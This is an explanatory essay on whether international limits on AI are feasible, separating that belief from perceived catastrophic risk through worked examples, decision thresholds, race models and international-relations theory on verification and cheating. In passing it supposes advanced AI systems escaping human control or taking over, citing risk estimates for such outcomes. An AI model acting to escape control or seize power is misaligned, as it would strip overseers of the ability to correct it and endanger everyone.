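# Perceived feasibility of international AI cooperation as a dimension separate from perceived risk

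## What does it mean to think international limits on AI are feasible?

International limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would be rules that states set for one another about how powerful AI systems may become, or how fast. Most people who want such rules fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping human control or by helping someone build a biological weapon. But people who share that fear can want governments to do different things. Suppose that Ruth and Daniel agree on what an AI catastrophe would be and both put the chance of one at one in five. Ruth wants the United States and China to sign a binding treaty that caps the most powerful systems. Daniel wants the United States to build those systems first, with government funding and protection. Ruth thinks a treaty would have a fair chance if a government put real effort into it. Daniel thinks China might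 well sign but would then cheat undetected.

Ruth and Daniel differ in the perceived feasibility of international limits, which is an actor's estimate of how likely it is that states would agree on a limit, verify it and enforce it if someone seriously attempted one. The actor may be a person, a company or a government. Ruth and Daniel have the same perceived risk, which is an actor's estimate of how likely and how bad a catastrophe from advanced AI would be. The example also holds fixed other things they could differ over, such as how far they trust the American government with so powerful a technology.

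Perceived feasibility combines three judgments: whether rival states would agree to a limit, whether each could check that the others were keeping it, and whether the others could respond to a violation before the violator benefited from it.

States can fail to agree on a limit even if they trust that it can be verified. After the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by a lot, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A leader who reasons that way has reason to refuse even a limit that inspectors could check perfectly. Verification can also fail after everyone has signed. War on the Rocks (2026), a magazine on defence and strategy, argues that because AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses,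 cheating is hard to detect and states are unwilling to disclose what they have. Finally, states may know about a breach but have no good way to respond. In 2023, for example, Russia openly announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a voluntary European arrangement. With AI, the worry is breakout, in which a party moves from compliance to a decisive violation before others can respond. If breakout takes weeks and sanctions take a year to hurt, sanctions would come too late even if inspectors detected the violation immediately.

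All three questions depend on what physical thing a treaty would regulate. A company builds an advanced model in a training run, weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. A treaty could set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which developers must declare a run, admit inspectors or stop. It could also require states to account for their chips or open their data centres. Governments already restrict access to chips without any agreement. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Export controls of this kind are evidence that AI can be regulated through chips, but because they don't need China's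 consent, they don't show that the two states could agree on a limit.

### The philosophers' account

Political philosophers have long dismissed one another's proposals as infeasible, but few had analysed the word before Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, took it up. Roughly, they hold, a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They propose one test that is categorical (can anyone do this at all?) and one that is comparative (is this more feasible than that?). Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, put both into symbols. In the binary sense, an outcome O is feasible if some agent has an action A that gives it any chance at all:

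P(O given A) > 0

In the scalar sense, which admits of degrees, the feasibility of O is its probability given the best action open to the agent:

P(O given the best A)

Hard constraints settle the binary question of whether something is feasible at all. They include the laws of logic and nature, and temporary limits such as current budgets and technology. Soft constraints make success less likely but not impossible. They can be economic, institutional or cultural, and Lawford-Smith adds other people's motivation. A treaty that relied on an inspection device nobody had yet invented would face a hard constraint now, but perhaps not in five years. Most of the obstacles people cite to limits on AI, such as mutual suspicion or the lack of an inspectorate, are soft constraints. The real dispute is over the scalar question of how likely agreement is. "China will never agree" is almost certainly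 false if taken literally as a hard constraint, but it is a serious claim if it means that China is very unlikely to agree.

The scalar probability assumes that the agent tries. On Lawford-Smith's account, the agent's own reluctance does not count against feasibility, because otherwise people could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Other people's reluctance does count, as in her example of emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving the country, but Australia could not easily take in North Korean immigrants, because Kim would first have to lift those restrictions.

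Trump's remark about brakes should likewise not lower a White House adviser's estimate of whether a limit is feasible, since it reflects what the president wants, which could change. It should lower the estimate of an official in Beijing, because no Chinese offer can succeed unless the United States signs. "Seriously attempted" therefore has to mean an attempt by the state, or group of states, whose policy is in question, with the rival's response still uncertain. If the definition assumed that both sides were trying wholeheartedly, it would rule out most doubts about the other side's willingness.

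Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the view that feasibility depends on the agent. The philosopher David Wiens objects that even soft constraints have hard limits behind them, because the world's stock of money, institutions and motivation is finite. Silva answers that some limits can be hard while others are soft, and that what matters is the stock available to each agent. A US senator can help pass a health bill by voting for it, while volunteers with day jobs would first have to change the minds of voters and politicians. By the same reasoning, a campaign group and a US president could correctly give different odds for the same AI treaty.

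Some philosophers think the conditional account assumes too much by supposing that agents try. Southwood, in *The feasibility issue*, describes an imaginary Michael Phelps whose phobia of jellyfish stops him from trying to rescue a drowning swimmer. He would succeed if he tried, so the conditional account makes the rescue feasible, which seems wrong to many people. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* makes the general point that the account misses whatever prevents agents from trying. The objection has less force for AI limits than it first appears to. A Senate that would refuse to ratify a treaty is a different agent from the president who negotiates it, so its resistance already lowers the odds of agreement. The account leaves out only the president's own willingness to try, and it seems cleaner to estimate that as a separate probability.

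Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has some procedure for deciding together, which two rival governments lack. It may be feasible for the United States to stop training larger models and feasible for China to do so, but whether they could stop together is a further question, as Southwood says of joint activities in general. This is a good reason to estimate the feasibility of agreement separately instead of inferring it from what each state could do alone.

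### What the estimate leaves out

Whether someone thinks a limit is feasible is separate from whether they think it would be good. A person can think a worldwide halt is achievable but would waste AI's enormous benefits, or that it is the best outcome available but hopeless. People often blur the two judgements by calling a plan "infeasible" when they mean that its drawbacks are too great. Southwood separates the question of whether a plan could be done from whether it would be burdensome, even extremely so. Trump's further comment in September, that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", expresses his view that cooperation would be a bad bargain, not a view on whether a limit would work if he wanted one. Feasibility also differs from ease. Lawford-Smith notes that putting all one's money on black at a casino is easy, but doubles it slightly less than half the time. Ten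 years of exhausting diplomacy might be more likely to succeed.

Feasibility is also different from the chance that anyone will try. In one of Southwood's examples, Australia could invade Tuvalu but almost certainly won't. The chance that a treaty will exist is the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Someone who gives the attempt one chance in twenty and its success one in three should forecast a treaty at under 2 per cent. That forecast may look like deep pessimism about cooperation, but it is low mainly because the forecaster doubts that politicians will try.

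Finally, an estimate of feasibility is a belief and may be wrong. Lawford-Smith observes that people once asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible, and we know it was because it happened. She thinks we can only make more or less educated guesses about universal nuclear disarmament. The same is true of a limit on AI capabilities between great powers. There is no record of attempts from which to work out the true odds, so informed people can disagree considerably.

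A usable estimate of feasibility should also specify when a limit would start and how long it would last. Lawford-Smith counts an outcome as feasible only if it would be reasonably stable, and governments might be able to keep a limit for six months but not for twenty years. What agents can do later depends partly on what they do now, so a limit that is out of reach in 2027 might be achievable in 2032 if governments started training inspectors today.

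### Multiplying the three parts

If each of the three questions gets a probability, perceived feasibility is their product:

f = P(agree) × P(verifiable if agreed) × P(enforceable if both)

Suppose Ruth thinks a serious attempt at some treaty has a 0.6 chance of reaching agreement, a 0.7 chance of being verifiable if agreed, and a 0.8 chance of being enforceable if verifiable. These and later figures are illustrative. Her estimate that the attempt will succeed is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. Daniel gives the same chances for agreement and enforcement but only 0.2 for verification, so his estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.096. Their disagreement about verification alone makes his estimate less than a third of hers. Although Ruth is more optimistic, she still thinks the attempt has about a two in three chance of failing.

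The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so one severe doubt is enough to make it low. It also doesn't show which factor is in doubt. A third person, Mark, might think inspection fairly easy and Chinese consent very unlikely. His estimate would be 0.16 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.096, the same as Daniel's. Suppose engineers then demonstrate a much better way to monitor data centres, and both men raise their figure for verification to 0.9. Daniel's estimate rises to 0.432, which is higher than Ruth's original estimate, while Mark's rises only to about 0.115.

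The "if" in each term means that the previous step is assumed to have succeeded. P(verifiable if agreed) is the chance of adequate checking in cases where states have signed, and in many of those cases they will have signed because the inspection rules satisfied them. Someone who estimates each number without assuming that the previous step succeeded will tend to count the same doubt two or three times. The chance of agreement also depends on whether states expect the agreement to be verifiable. A government that expects undetectable cheating may refuse to sign, which would lower Daniel's 0.6, or it may sign more readily because a promise that nobody can check commits it to little. Using 0.6 for both Ruth and Daniel is therefore a simplification.

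### Feasible for which limit?

These numbers are meaningful only when the limit is specified. Ruth might rate three proposals as follows, assuming her treaty above requires large training runs to be declared.

| Proposal | Agree | Verifiable if agreed | Enforceable if both | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline for AI incidents | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Duty to declare training runs above a compute threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
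| Halt to training more powerful models | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The odds need not fall in every column as the proposal gets stricter. Ruth rates the halt slightly easier to verify than the declared threshold, because a cheater would have no lawful large runs to hide among. She rates it harder to enforce, because a state that cheats after everyone else has stopped gains the most. Daniel might give the hotline nearly the same score as Ruth but differ from her sharply on the other two proposals. Because each of them holds several beliefs about feasibility, both could answer yes or both could answer no when asked whether "cooperation on AI" is feasible, depending on which row they had in mind.

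Most of the diplomacy of late 2026 belongs in the top row. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks. War on the Rocks classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce uncertainty between rivals without limiting what either can build, and notes that they come with no verification or enforcement. Since such measures aren't strictly limits, success with them is weak evidence that a halt is feasible.

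In November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This would limit the use of AI rather than its power. Although the leaders have agreed, by the American account, Bessent described no way for either side to check on the other in the remarks AsiaOne carried, and it is hard to see how an outsider would establish that a person had made a given decision. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). No one can sensibly put odds on these yet, because "joint guardrails" could describe any row of the table.

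Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, judged the rows very differently before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him leeway to approve talks, Chan said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". His treaty forecast combines the chance that either government makes a serious attempt with the chance that the attempt would succeed, so someone with Ruth's numbers could agree with it.

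## Why is this belief separate from how dangerous someone thinks AI is?

Ruth and Daniel fear the same catastrophe equally but want opposite policies. A simple rule, invented for illustration along with its numbers, shows how both can be reasoning correctly. It assumes they care only about making a catastrophe as unlikely as possible.

So far Ruth and Daniel have shared a single figure for the danger, one in five. To choose between policies they need to know how dangerous each policy would be, so three figures replace the single one:

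- q is the chance of catastrophe if the United States runs a national project, a state-backed effort to reach the most advanced AI before its rivals.
- a is the chance of catastrophe if states make an agreement and it works.
- r is the chance of catastrophe if the United States seeks an agreement, fails, and loses its lead over China by trying.

Both think a is the lowest, because developers who aren't racing can spend more time on safety. They think r is the highest, because the United States would have to race from a weaker position after slowing down while China carried on.

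A country that seeks an agreement succeeds with probability f, its perceived feasibility, and fails with probability 1 − f. Its chance of catastrophe is therefore:

f × a + (1 − f) × r

Seeking an agreement is safer than a national project when this is less than q, which rearranges to:

f > (r − q) / (r − a)

The threshold on the right-hand side is how much worse a failed attempt is than a national project, divided by how much worse it is than a successful attempt.

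Suppose q is 0.30, r is 0.40 and a is 0.05. The threshold for f is then 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29. Ruth put f at 0.336, so she thinks seeking a treaty carries a 0.282 chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 0.30 chance with a national project. Daniel doubts that anyone could verify a treaty and put f at 0.096, so he thinks seeking one carries a 0.366 chance. Ruth should therefore seek a treaty and Daniel should back the national project, although they agree on all three risks.

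Compared with a national project, a successful attempt at international cooperation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points and a failed one raises it by 10, so the attempt is worth making if the odds of success are better than 2 to 5. Ruth thinks they are about 1 to 2, and Daniel about 1 to 9.

### Doubling the danger

Now suppose an alarming accident convinces both Ruth and Daniel that AI is twice as dangerous as they thought, whatever governments do. Then q is 0.60, r is 0.80 and a is 0.10. The threshold is 0.20 / 0.70, which is still about 0.29, so Ruth still wants a treaty and Daniel still wants a national project. Multiplying all three risks by the same number never changes the threshold, because the number cancels. Their preferences also stay the same if they come to think a catastrophe would kill ten times as many people, because every option gets ten times worse.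 In this sense, perceived feasibility is separate from perceived risk.

The accident does make the choice matter more. Ruth now thinks seeking a treaty would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3.5 percentage points, up from 1.8. Daniel thinks it would raise the chance by about 13 points, up from 7. So the accident could make them argue harder without bringing them closer to agreement. It might also frighten China into wanting a deal, but that would affect their choice by raising f.

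For the same reason, a person's overall estimate of the danger reveals little about which policy they should favour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, collects several such estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Any of these numbers could belong to Ruth or to Daniel, because none of them gives the risk under each policy separately.

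In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes five levels of effort against the risk that AI systems take over. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years of careful work, and he puts the risk of takeover under it at 7 per cent. Under Plan B the US government secures one to three years for safety work, and under Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Plan E involves almost no effort, and he puts the risk under it at 75 per cent. Although Plan A has the lowest risk, Greenblatt thinks people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which need much less political will. His recommendation depends on how likely each plan is as well as how safe it would be. That likelihood includes whether governments would try to cooperate, so it is broader than feasibility. Still, someone could accept all his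 risk figures and choose Plan A because they expected more from governments.

### When a lead hardly helps

The threshold stays put only if all the risks rise in proportion. It moves a great deal if q changes while the others stay the same. Here r remains 0.40 and a remains 0.05:

| Chance of catastrophe under a national project (q) | Threshold for f | Ruth (f = 0.336) | Daniel (f = 0.096) |
|---|---|---|---|
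| 0.10 | 0.86 | National project | National project |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | National project | National project |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | Treaty | National project |
| 0.39 | 0.03 | Treaty | Treaty |

In the bottom row, a lead over China lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Daniel would lose almost nothing if a treaty failed, so he should seek one even though he thinks it has only a one in ten chance of working. In the top row, the lead is so valuable that Ruth should give up on a treaty that she thinks has a one in three chance of working.

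A person's row depends mostly on the kind of danger they fear. Someone who worries that a reckless rival will build a weapon with AI has good reason to value a lead, since a careful country that developed the capability first could prepare defences. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control very advanced AI will value a lead much less, because winning the race would mean being the first to lose control. If Daniel came to believe that control was that hard, he could change sides without becoming any more hopeful about China. So perceived risk affects the choice through the differences between the three risks, not through their overall size.

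In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) would substantially increase catastrophic risk, partly by making nuclear war more likely and partly by undermining safety research. They also doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough to dominate its rivals. They then argue that cooperation is a viable alternative. The first two claims are about the risks and the third is about feasibility. Someone who fully accepted the first two would need very little confidence in the third to prefer cooperation to racing, whereas someone who thought a lead was valuable would need a lot.

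The threshold also depends on which agreement is proposed. Ruth gave an f of only 0.06 to a halt in training more powerful models. Even if a halt removed the danger entirely, so that a was zero, the threshold would be 0.25, and she shouldn't risk the American lead for it. A hotline for AI incidents would barely reduce the danger, but it passes easily because a failed attempt to set one up would do no harm. That makes r equal to q and the threshold zero.

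### What the rule leaves out

So far, Ruth and Daniel have cared only about catastrophe. But an agreement that slowed AI down would also delay any benefits from it, such as new medicines. Suppose Ruth considers that delay a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. A successful agreement is then 0.10 worse for her, which raises the threshold to 0.40. At 0.336, she is now below the threshold and would back the national project.

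Fear of domination by a rival has a different effect because it makes failure worse. Suppose Ruth thinks a failed attempt adds a 0.2 chance that China comes to dominate the United States, and considers that half as bad as a catastrophe. The total expected harm from failure is now 0.50 and the threshold is 0.44, so again she backs the project. If she then decides a catastrophe would be ten times worse than she had assumed, and domination no worse, the threshold falls to 0.31 and she returns to the treaty. So when someone also fears domination, how bad they think a catastrophe would be can change their choice. But the threshold never drops below the original 0.29, however bad they think a catastrophe would be, so believing it would be worse would never change Daniel's choice.

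*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off between catastrophe and victory. Two states can each race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in virtually every economically relevant field, or pause to make it safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses can still win, without that risk. The model measures the harm of a catastrophe, C, relative to the benefit of winning safely, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good.

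For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence can be built and expect the winner to take everything, the model's formulas give two thresholds for C. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when C is above about 1.6. If its rival races, the state does better to pause only when C is above about 8.9. If the loser would keep 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

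Between the two thresholds, each state should do whatever it expects the other to do. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. A state that thinks its rival will keep to a pause should pause, while one that fears catastrophe just as much but has less faith in its rival should race. Outside this range, states that think a catastrophe would do little harm race, and states that think it would be terrible enough pause, whatever they expect their rival to do. The two beliefs are therefore only partly independent, and beliefs about feasibility matter most for people whose fear of catastrophe is moderate.

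When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model also assumes that both states have the same C and choose only once. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues treat self-interest as necessary for a moratorium but don't claim it is enough, since states might still be unable to verify one. Two governments that both wanted to pause could therefore still have a low f.

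*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race to AGI however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, but the first to reach AGI gains decisive dominance. A player that holds back gives up its chance at dominance and may still suffer a catastrophe that someone else causes. Whether fear leads to caution seems to depend largely on whether a careful state can still expect to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, and by winning it prevents the catastrophe, so more fear gives it more reason to be careful.

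The rule also treats every agreement as either working or failing, though many would work for a while and then fail. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group calls for a "verified slowdown". One commenter on the announcement thought the group expected the treaty to collapse eventually and valued it for the safety research that people could do before then. On that reading, the rule would count the treaty as a failure even though it had done most of what its designers wanted.

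Suppose half of all failures are slow, and that safety work done in the meantime leaves the chance of catastrophe at 0.25 after a slow failure. The average chance of catastrophe after a failure is then 0.325, and the threshold falls to about 0.09. Daniel's 0.096 is just above that, so he would seek a treaty. But a slow failure could be worse than a fast one, because the two sides might have stockpiled chips during the treaty and could race faster when it ended. If slow failures left the chance at 0.50, the average would be 0.45 and the threshold would be about 0.38, so Ruth would join Daniel in backing the national project. People who agree on f can therefore disagree about whether to seek a treaty because they expect agreements to break down in different ways.

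### A map that assumes every strategy is feasible

Most discussions of strategy emphasize the risks. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), a study for the research group Convergence Analysis, compares three broad plans. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules give an advantage to trustworthy developers, who build defences against dangerous AI before others can build it. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over or closely directs its AI companies and tries to get far ahead. Under a Global Moratorium, states together slow or stop the most advanced work, mainly by controlling large training runs and the chips they need.

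The study places these plans on two axes. The first is the difficulty of alignment, or getting AI systems to act reliably as people intend, rated from 1 to 10. Current techniques are enough at levels 1 to 3, and experimental ones work at levels 4 to 7. From level 8 up, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The second axis is timelines, the number of years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker. Fewer than five years counts as short and more than twenty as long.

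Cooperative Development does best when alignment is easier and timelines are longer, and if timelines are long enough, it is the best strategy however hard alignment is. Strategic Advantage does best when timelines are short and alignment is easy or moderately hard. A Global Moratorium does best when alignment is very hard, unless timelines are long. It also becomes more attractive if powerful AI is extremely close, even when alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

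SammyDMartin and colleagues rank the plans separately by "feasibility to enact", with Cooperative Development first, Strategic Advantage second and a Global Moratorium last. In December 2024, they pointed out that governments had already set up AI safety institutes and held international summits, which fit the first plan. Some governments were investing in domestic chip-making, which fit the second, while moratorium proposals had made little progress in legislatures.

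This ranking doesn't affect the map, because the authors assume there that all three plans are feasible in principle, though not equally easy. They do this to compare the plans with one another across many possible futures instead of judging each alone. They don't regard any of the plans as fundamentally infeasible, and they assume, among other things, that good-faith dealings with China are possible. They also assume that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between the plans, which they admit is unrealistic. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of two variables. A reader who strongly dislikes Strategic Advantage for other reasons can still learn from the map that it becomes less bad when alignment is easier.

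But such a map gives each point one colour, so it can't show why two people at the same point disagree. Suppose that Ruth and a more hopeful friend both think alignment is moderately hard and powerful AI is four years away. The study finds that either Strategic Advantage or a Global Moratorium could be best there, depending on how hard alignment is and on other assumptions. Ruth thinks a moratorium has a 0.06 chance of working, and her friend thinks it has a 0.3 chance. With the original risks, a moratorium is worth seeking only if that chance is above 0.29, so the friend should seek one and Ruth should not.

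The ranking by feasibility to enact can't fill this gap. It measures how easily people who work on AI governance could persuade the relevant actors to adopt a plan, and it explicitly excludes the plan's chance of success. The US government might be easy to persuade to sign a treaty that China would then break. A ranking also gives only the order of the plans, not how feasible each one is, so it can't be compared with a threshold.

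Feasibility can matter even at the hardest end of the map. SammyDMartin and colleagues describe development there as a "suicide race" in which it makes no difference who wins. In the terms of the rule, q is then as high as r, so the threshold is zero and even a hopeless-looking moratorium is worth trying. But they also warn that a failed moratorium could be much worse than none if it slowed the most cautious developers the most. That would put r back above q, and the decision would again depend on feasibility. If the map had a third axis for f, the moratorium's share would shrink towards the hardest cases for someone as doubtful about a halt as Ruth, and spread into the moderate ones for her friend.

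## Why do realists and institutionalists disagree about cooperation between rivals?

International relations scholars were debating whether rivals can cooperate long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Daniel, who expects China to sign a treaty and then cheat, thinks much like a realist. Realists expect states without a common authority to distrust one another and guard their relative power. Ruth, who hopes for a treaty with inspections, is closer to the institutionalists, who expect rules, information and repeated dealings to make cooperation possible even between self-interested rivals.

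*The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) assumes, as realists do, that states are self-interested, that no higher authority can enforce agreements, and that states cooperate only where they have significant interests in common. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994), a realist paper, grants that even competing states cooperate frequently. The two schools disagree about how much institutions, meaning the rules that states negotiate and the bodies that administer them, affect cooperation. Mearsheimer thinks institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have minimal influence on what states do. Keohane and Martin think that, for any given distribution of power and interests, it matters whether an institution exists. For AI, the question is whether a good inspectorate could lead the United States and China to keep a limit that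 they would otherwise break.

### The realist case

Mearsheimer starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states; every state has some capacity to attack others; no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically about how to do it. None of these assumptions makes a state aggressive, but a state that cannot rule out an attack or count on rescue has reason to want more power than its neighbours. Even if the Chinese and American governments both had entirely peaceful aims, neither could prove it to the other.

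*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) showed how this uncertainty can keep states from getting something they all want. Jervis begins with a stag hunt, which has the same structure as the situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. All the hunters would rather share a stag than chase rabbits, but each will stay at his post only if he expects the others to. States have the further problem that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. Many of the things a state does to protect itself also make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do that could also raid German coasts and seize German colonies. Similarly, an AI model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them could also find flaws in Chinese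 software.

Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives this dilemma more than anything else. If a state could survive being cheated, it can wait to see what its rival does; otherwise it must act on the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American argument over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super". Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain". Neither view depended on how honest the Russians were. Similarly, two people who trust China equally can disagree about an AI treaty because only one of them thinks that whichever state builds very advanced AI first will gain a decisive advantage.

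The security dilemma also depends on technology. According to Jervis, it eases when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, since a state can then protect itself without alarming others. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because the same model can serve a hospital or a cyber unit. Nobody yet knows whether AI makes defending easier than attacking.

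Joseph Grieco added a second obstacle in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Institutionalists had concentrated on cheating, he argued, and had missed the problem of relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values cooperation at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds a gap between them. Suppose a pact to share methods for making AI reliable would bring a gain of 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If the United States didn't care about the gap, k would be zero and it would value the pact at 3. If k were 2, it would value the pact at 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 and refuse it. Perfect inspection would make no difference, since nobody in this example cheats. Grieco expected k to be low between allies and high between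 adversaries, who might one day turn a gain in wealth or technology into a military threat.

Institutionalists have two answers. The first is to change the terms. If negotiators moved one unit of the gain from China to the United States, each would get 4 and the objection would disappear. Keohane and Martin think institutions can help here by showing each side how the gains are divided and by evening them out over time. The second answer is that relative gains often matter little. Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Duncan Snidal, who found that concern about relative gains fades when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of meeting it.

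Snidal's point about the number of states gives little reason for optimism about AI, because two states are far ahead of the rest. His point about absolute gains is more useful. A limit that spared both countries a catastrophe might be worth 20 to the United States and 22 to China. Even with k at 2, the United States would value it at 20 − 2(22 − 20) = 16. Concern about relative gains is therefore a stronger objection to sharing useful technology than to a limit that prevents a disaster for both.

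In 1995 James Fearon raised a further problem by asking why states ever fight, given that war is destructive and both sides could avoid the damage by settling beforehand on the likely result. Suppose the United States and China are dividing influence worth 100, and that each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war but would suffer damage worth 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. Now suppose AI will soon raise the American chance of winning to 90 per cent. China would then expect 10 − 10 = 0 from fighting, and the United States could demand nearly everything. American leaders can promise now not to do so, but China knows they will have little reason to keep the promise once they are that strong. China might therefore fight now, expecting 40, rather than accept almost nothing later.

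Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can arise without misunderstanding or malice when power shifts and nobody can enforce the earlier promise. He thought it especially severe when states are dividing something that is itself a source of power, such as high ground on a border, because a state that gives some up will bargain from a weaker position later. AI capability seems to be such a source of power. A state that gives up part of its lead cannot be sure that its rival won't use the new balance to ask for more. A limit on AI could remove the shift in power that causes the problem, which is a reason to want one, but only for as long as both sides expect the limit to last.

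### The institutionalist case

Institutionalists reply that states usually deal with each other repeatedly. Their standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two states have agreed to a limit, and in each round each state keeps it or breaks it. Each gets R if both keep it and P if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gets the temptation payoff, T, and the other gets the worst payoff.

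Suppose a state gets 5 (T) if it breaks the limit while its rival keeps it, 3 (R) if both keep it, 1 (P) if both break it, and 0 if it keeps the limit while its rival breaks it. In a single round, each state does better by breaking the limit whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both therefore break it and get 1, although both could have had 3.

Now suppose they play round after round, and that each intends to keep the limit until the other breaks it and then never to cooperate again. Let w be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. It is close to 1 if leaders are patient and expect the relationship to continue, and close to 0 if they care only about today. A state that keeps the limit for ever gets:

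R + wR + w²R + ... = R / (1 − w)

A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every round afterwards:

T + wP + w²P + ... = T + wP / (1 − w)

Keeping the limit is at least as good when:

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If breaking the limit were worth 20, because it gave the cheater a large lead in AI, the threshold would be 17/19, or about 0.89. The table compares three limits for a state whose weight on the future is 0.8. The first restricts states so little that breaking it is worth hardly more than keeping it.

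| Gain from breaking the limit (T) | Threshold for w | Total from keeping it | Total from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.05 | 15 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 15 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 15 | 24 |

The same two governments, equally patient in all three cases, keep the first two limits and break the third. This is why believing that one side could gain a decisive advantage makes people pessimistic about treaties, even if they think well of the other side.

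A decisive advantage is an even greater problem, because the model assumes that the victim can retaliate. If a cheater could dominate its rival and collect 5 in every round forever, it would get 5/(1 − w). For any value of w, this is more than the 3/(1 − w) it would get from mutual cooperation, so the limit would not hold however patient the rivals were.

In 1985, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four conditions that help make the future matter enough for rivals to cooperate: long time horizons, regular stakes from round to round, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when someone changes course. An inspectorate can supply the last two, and the formula shows how much they could matter. Suppose a round lasts a year because cheating takes a year to discover. With T at 20 and w at 0.8, the limit fails. If inspectors could discover cheating within three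 months, a cheater would collect only about a quarter of the year's gain before retaliation began. The threshold would still be 0.89, but the weight on the next round, now three months away, would be about 0.95, so the limit would hold, as it would with any delay shorter than about six months.

That calculation assumes that the gains from cheating arrive steadily. In a breakout, they could come all at once, before inspectors discovered anything. So Ruth and Daniel disagree about verification partly because they disagree about how fast a cheater could benefit.

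Retaliation makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to break the limit in every round, neither gains by keeping it, and mutual cheating is just as stable as mutual compliance. An actor's estimate of how feasible cooperation is can therefore affect how likely it is, since a government that is sure its rival will cheat has reason to cheat first.

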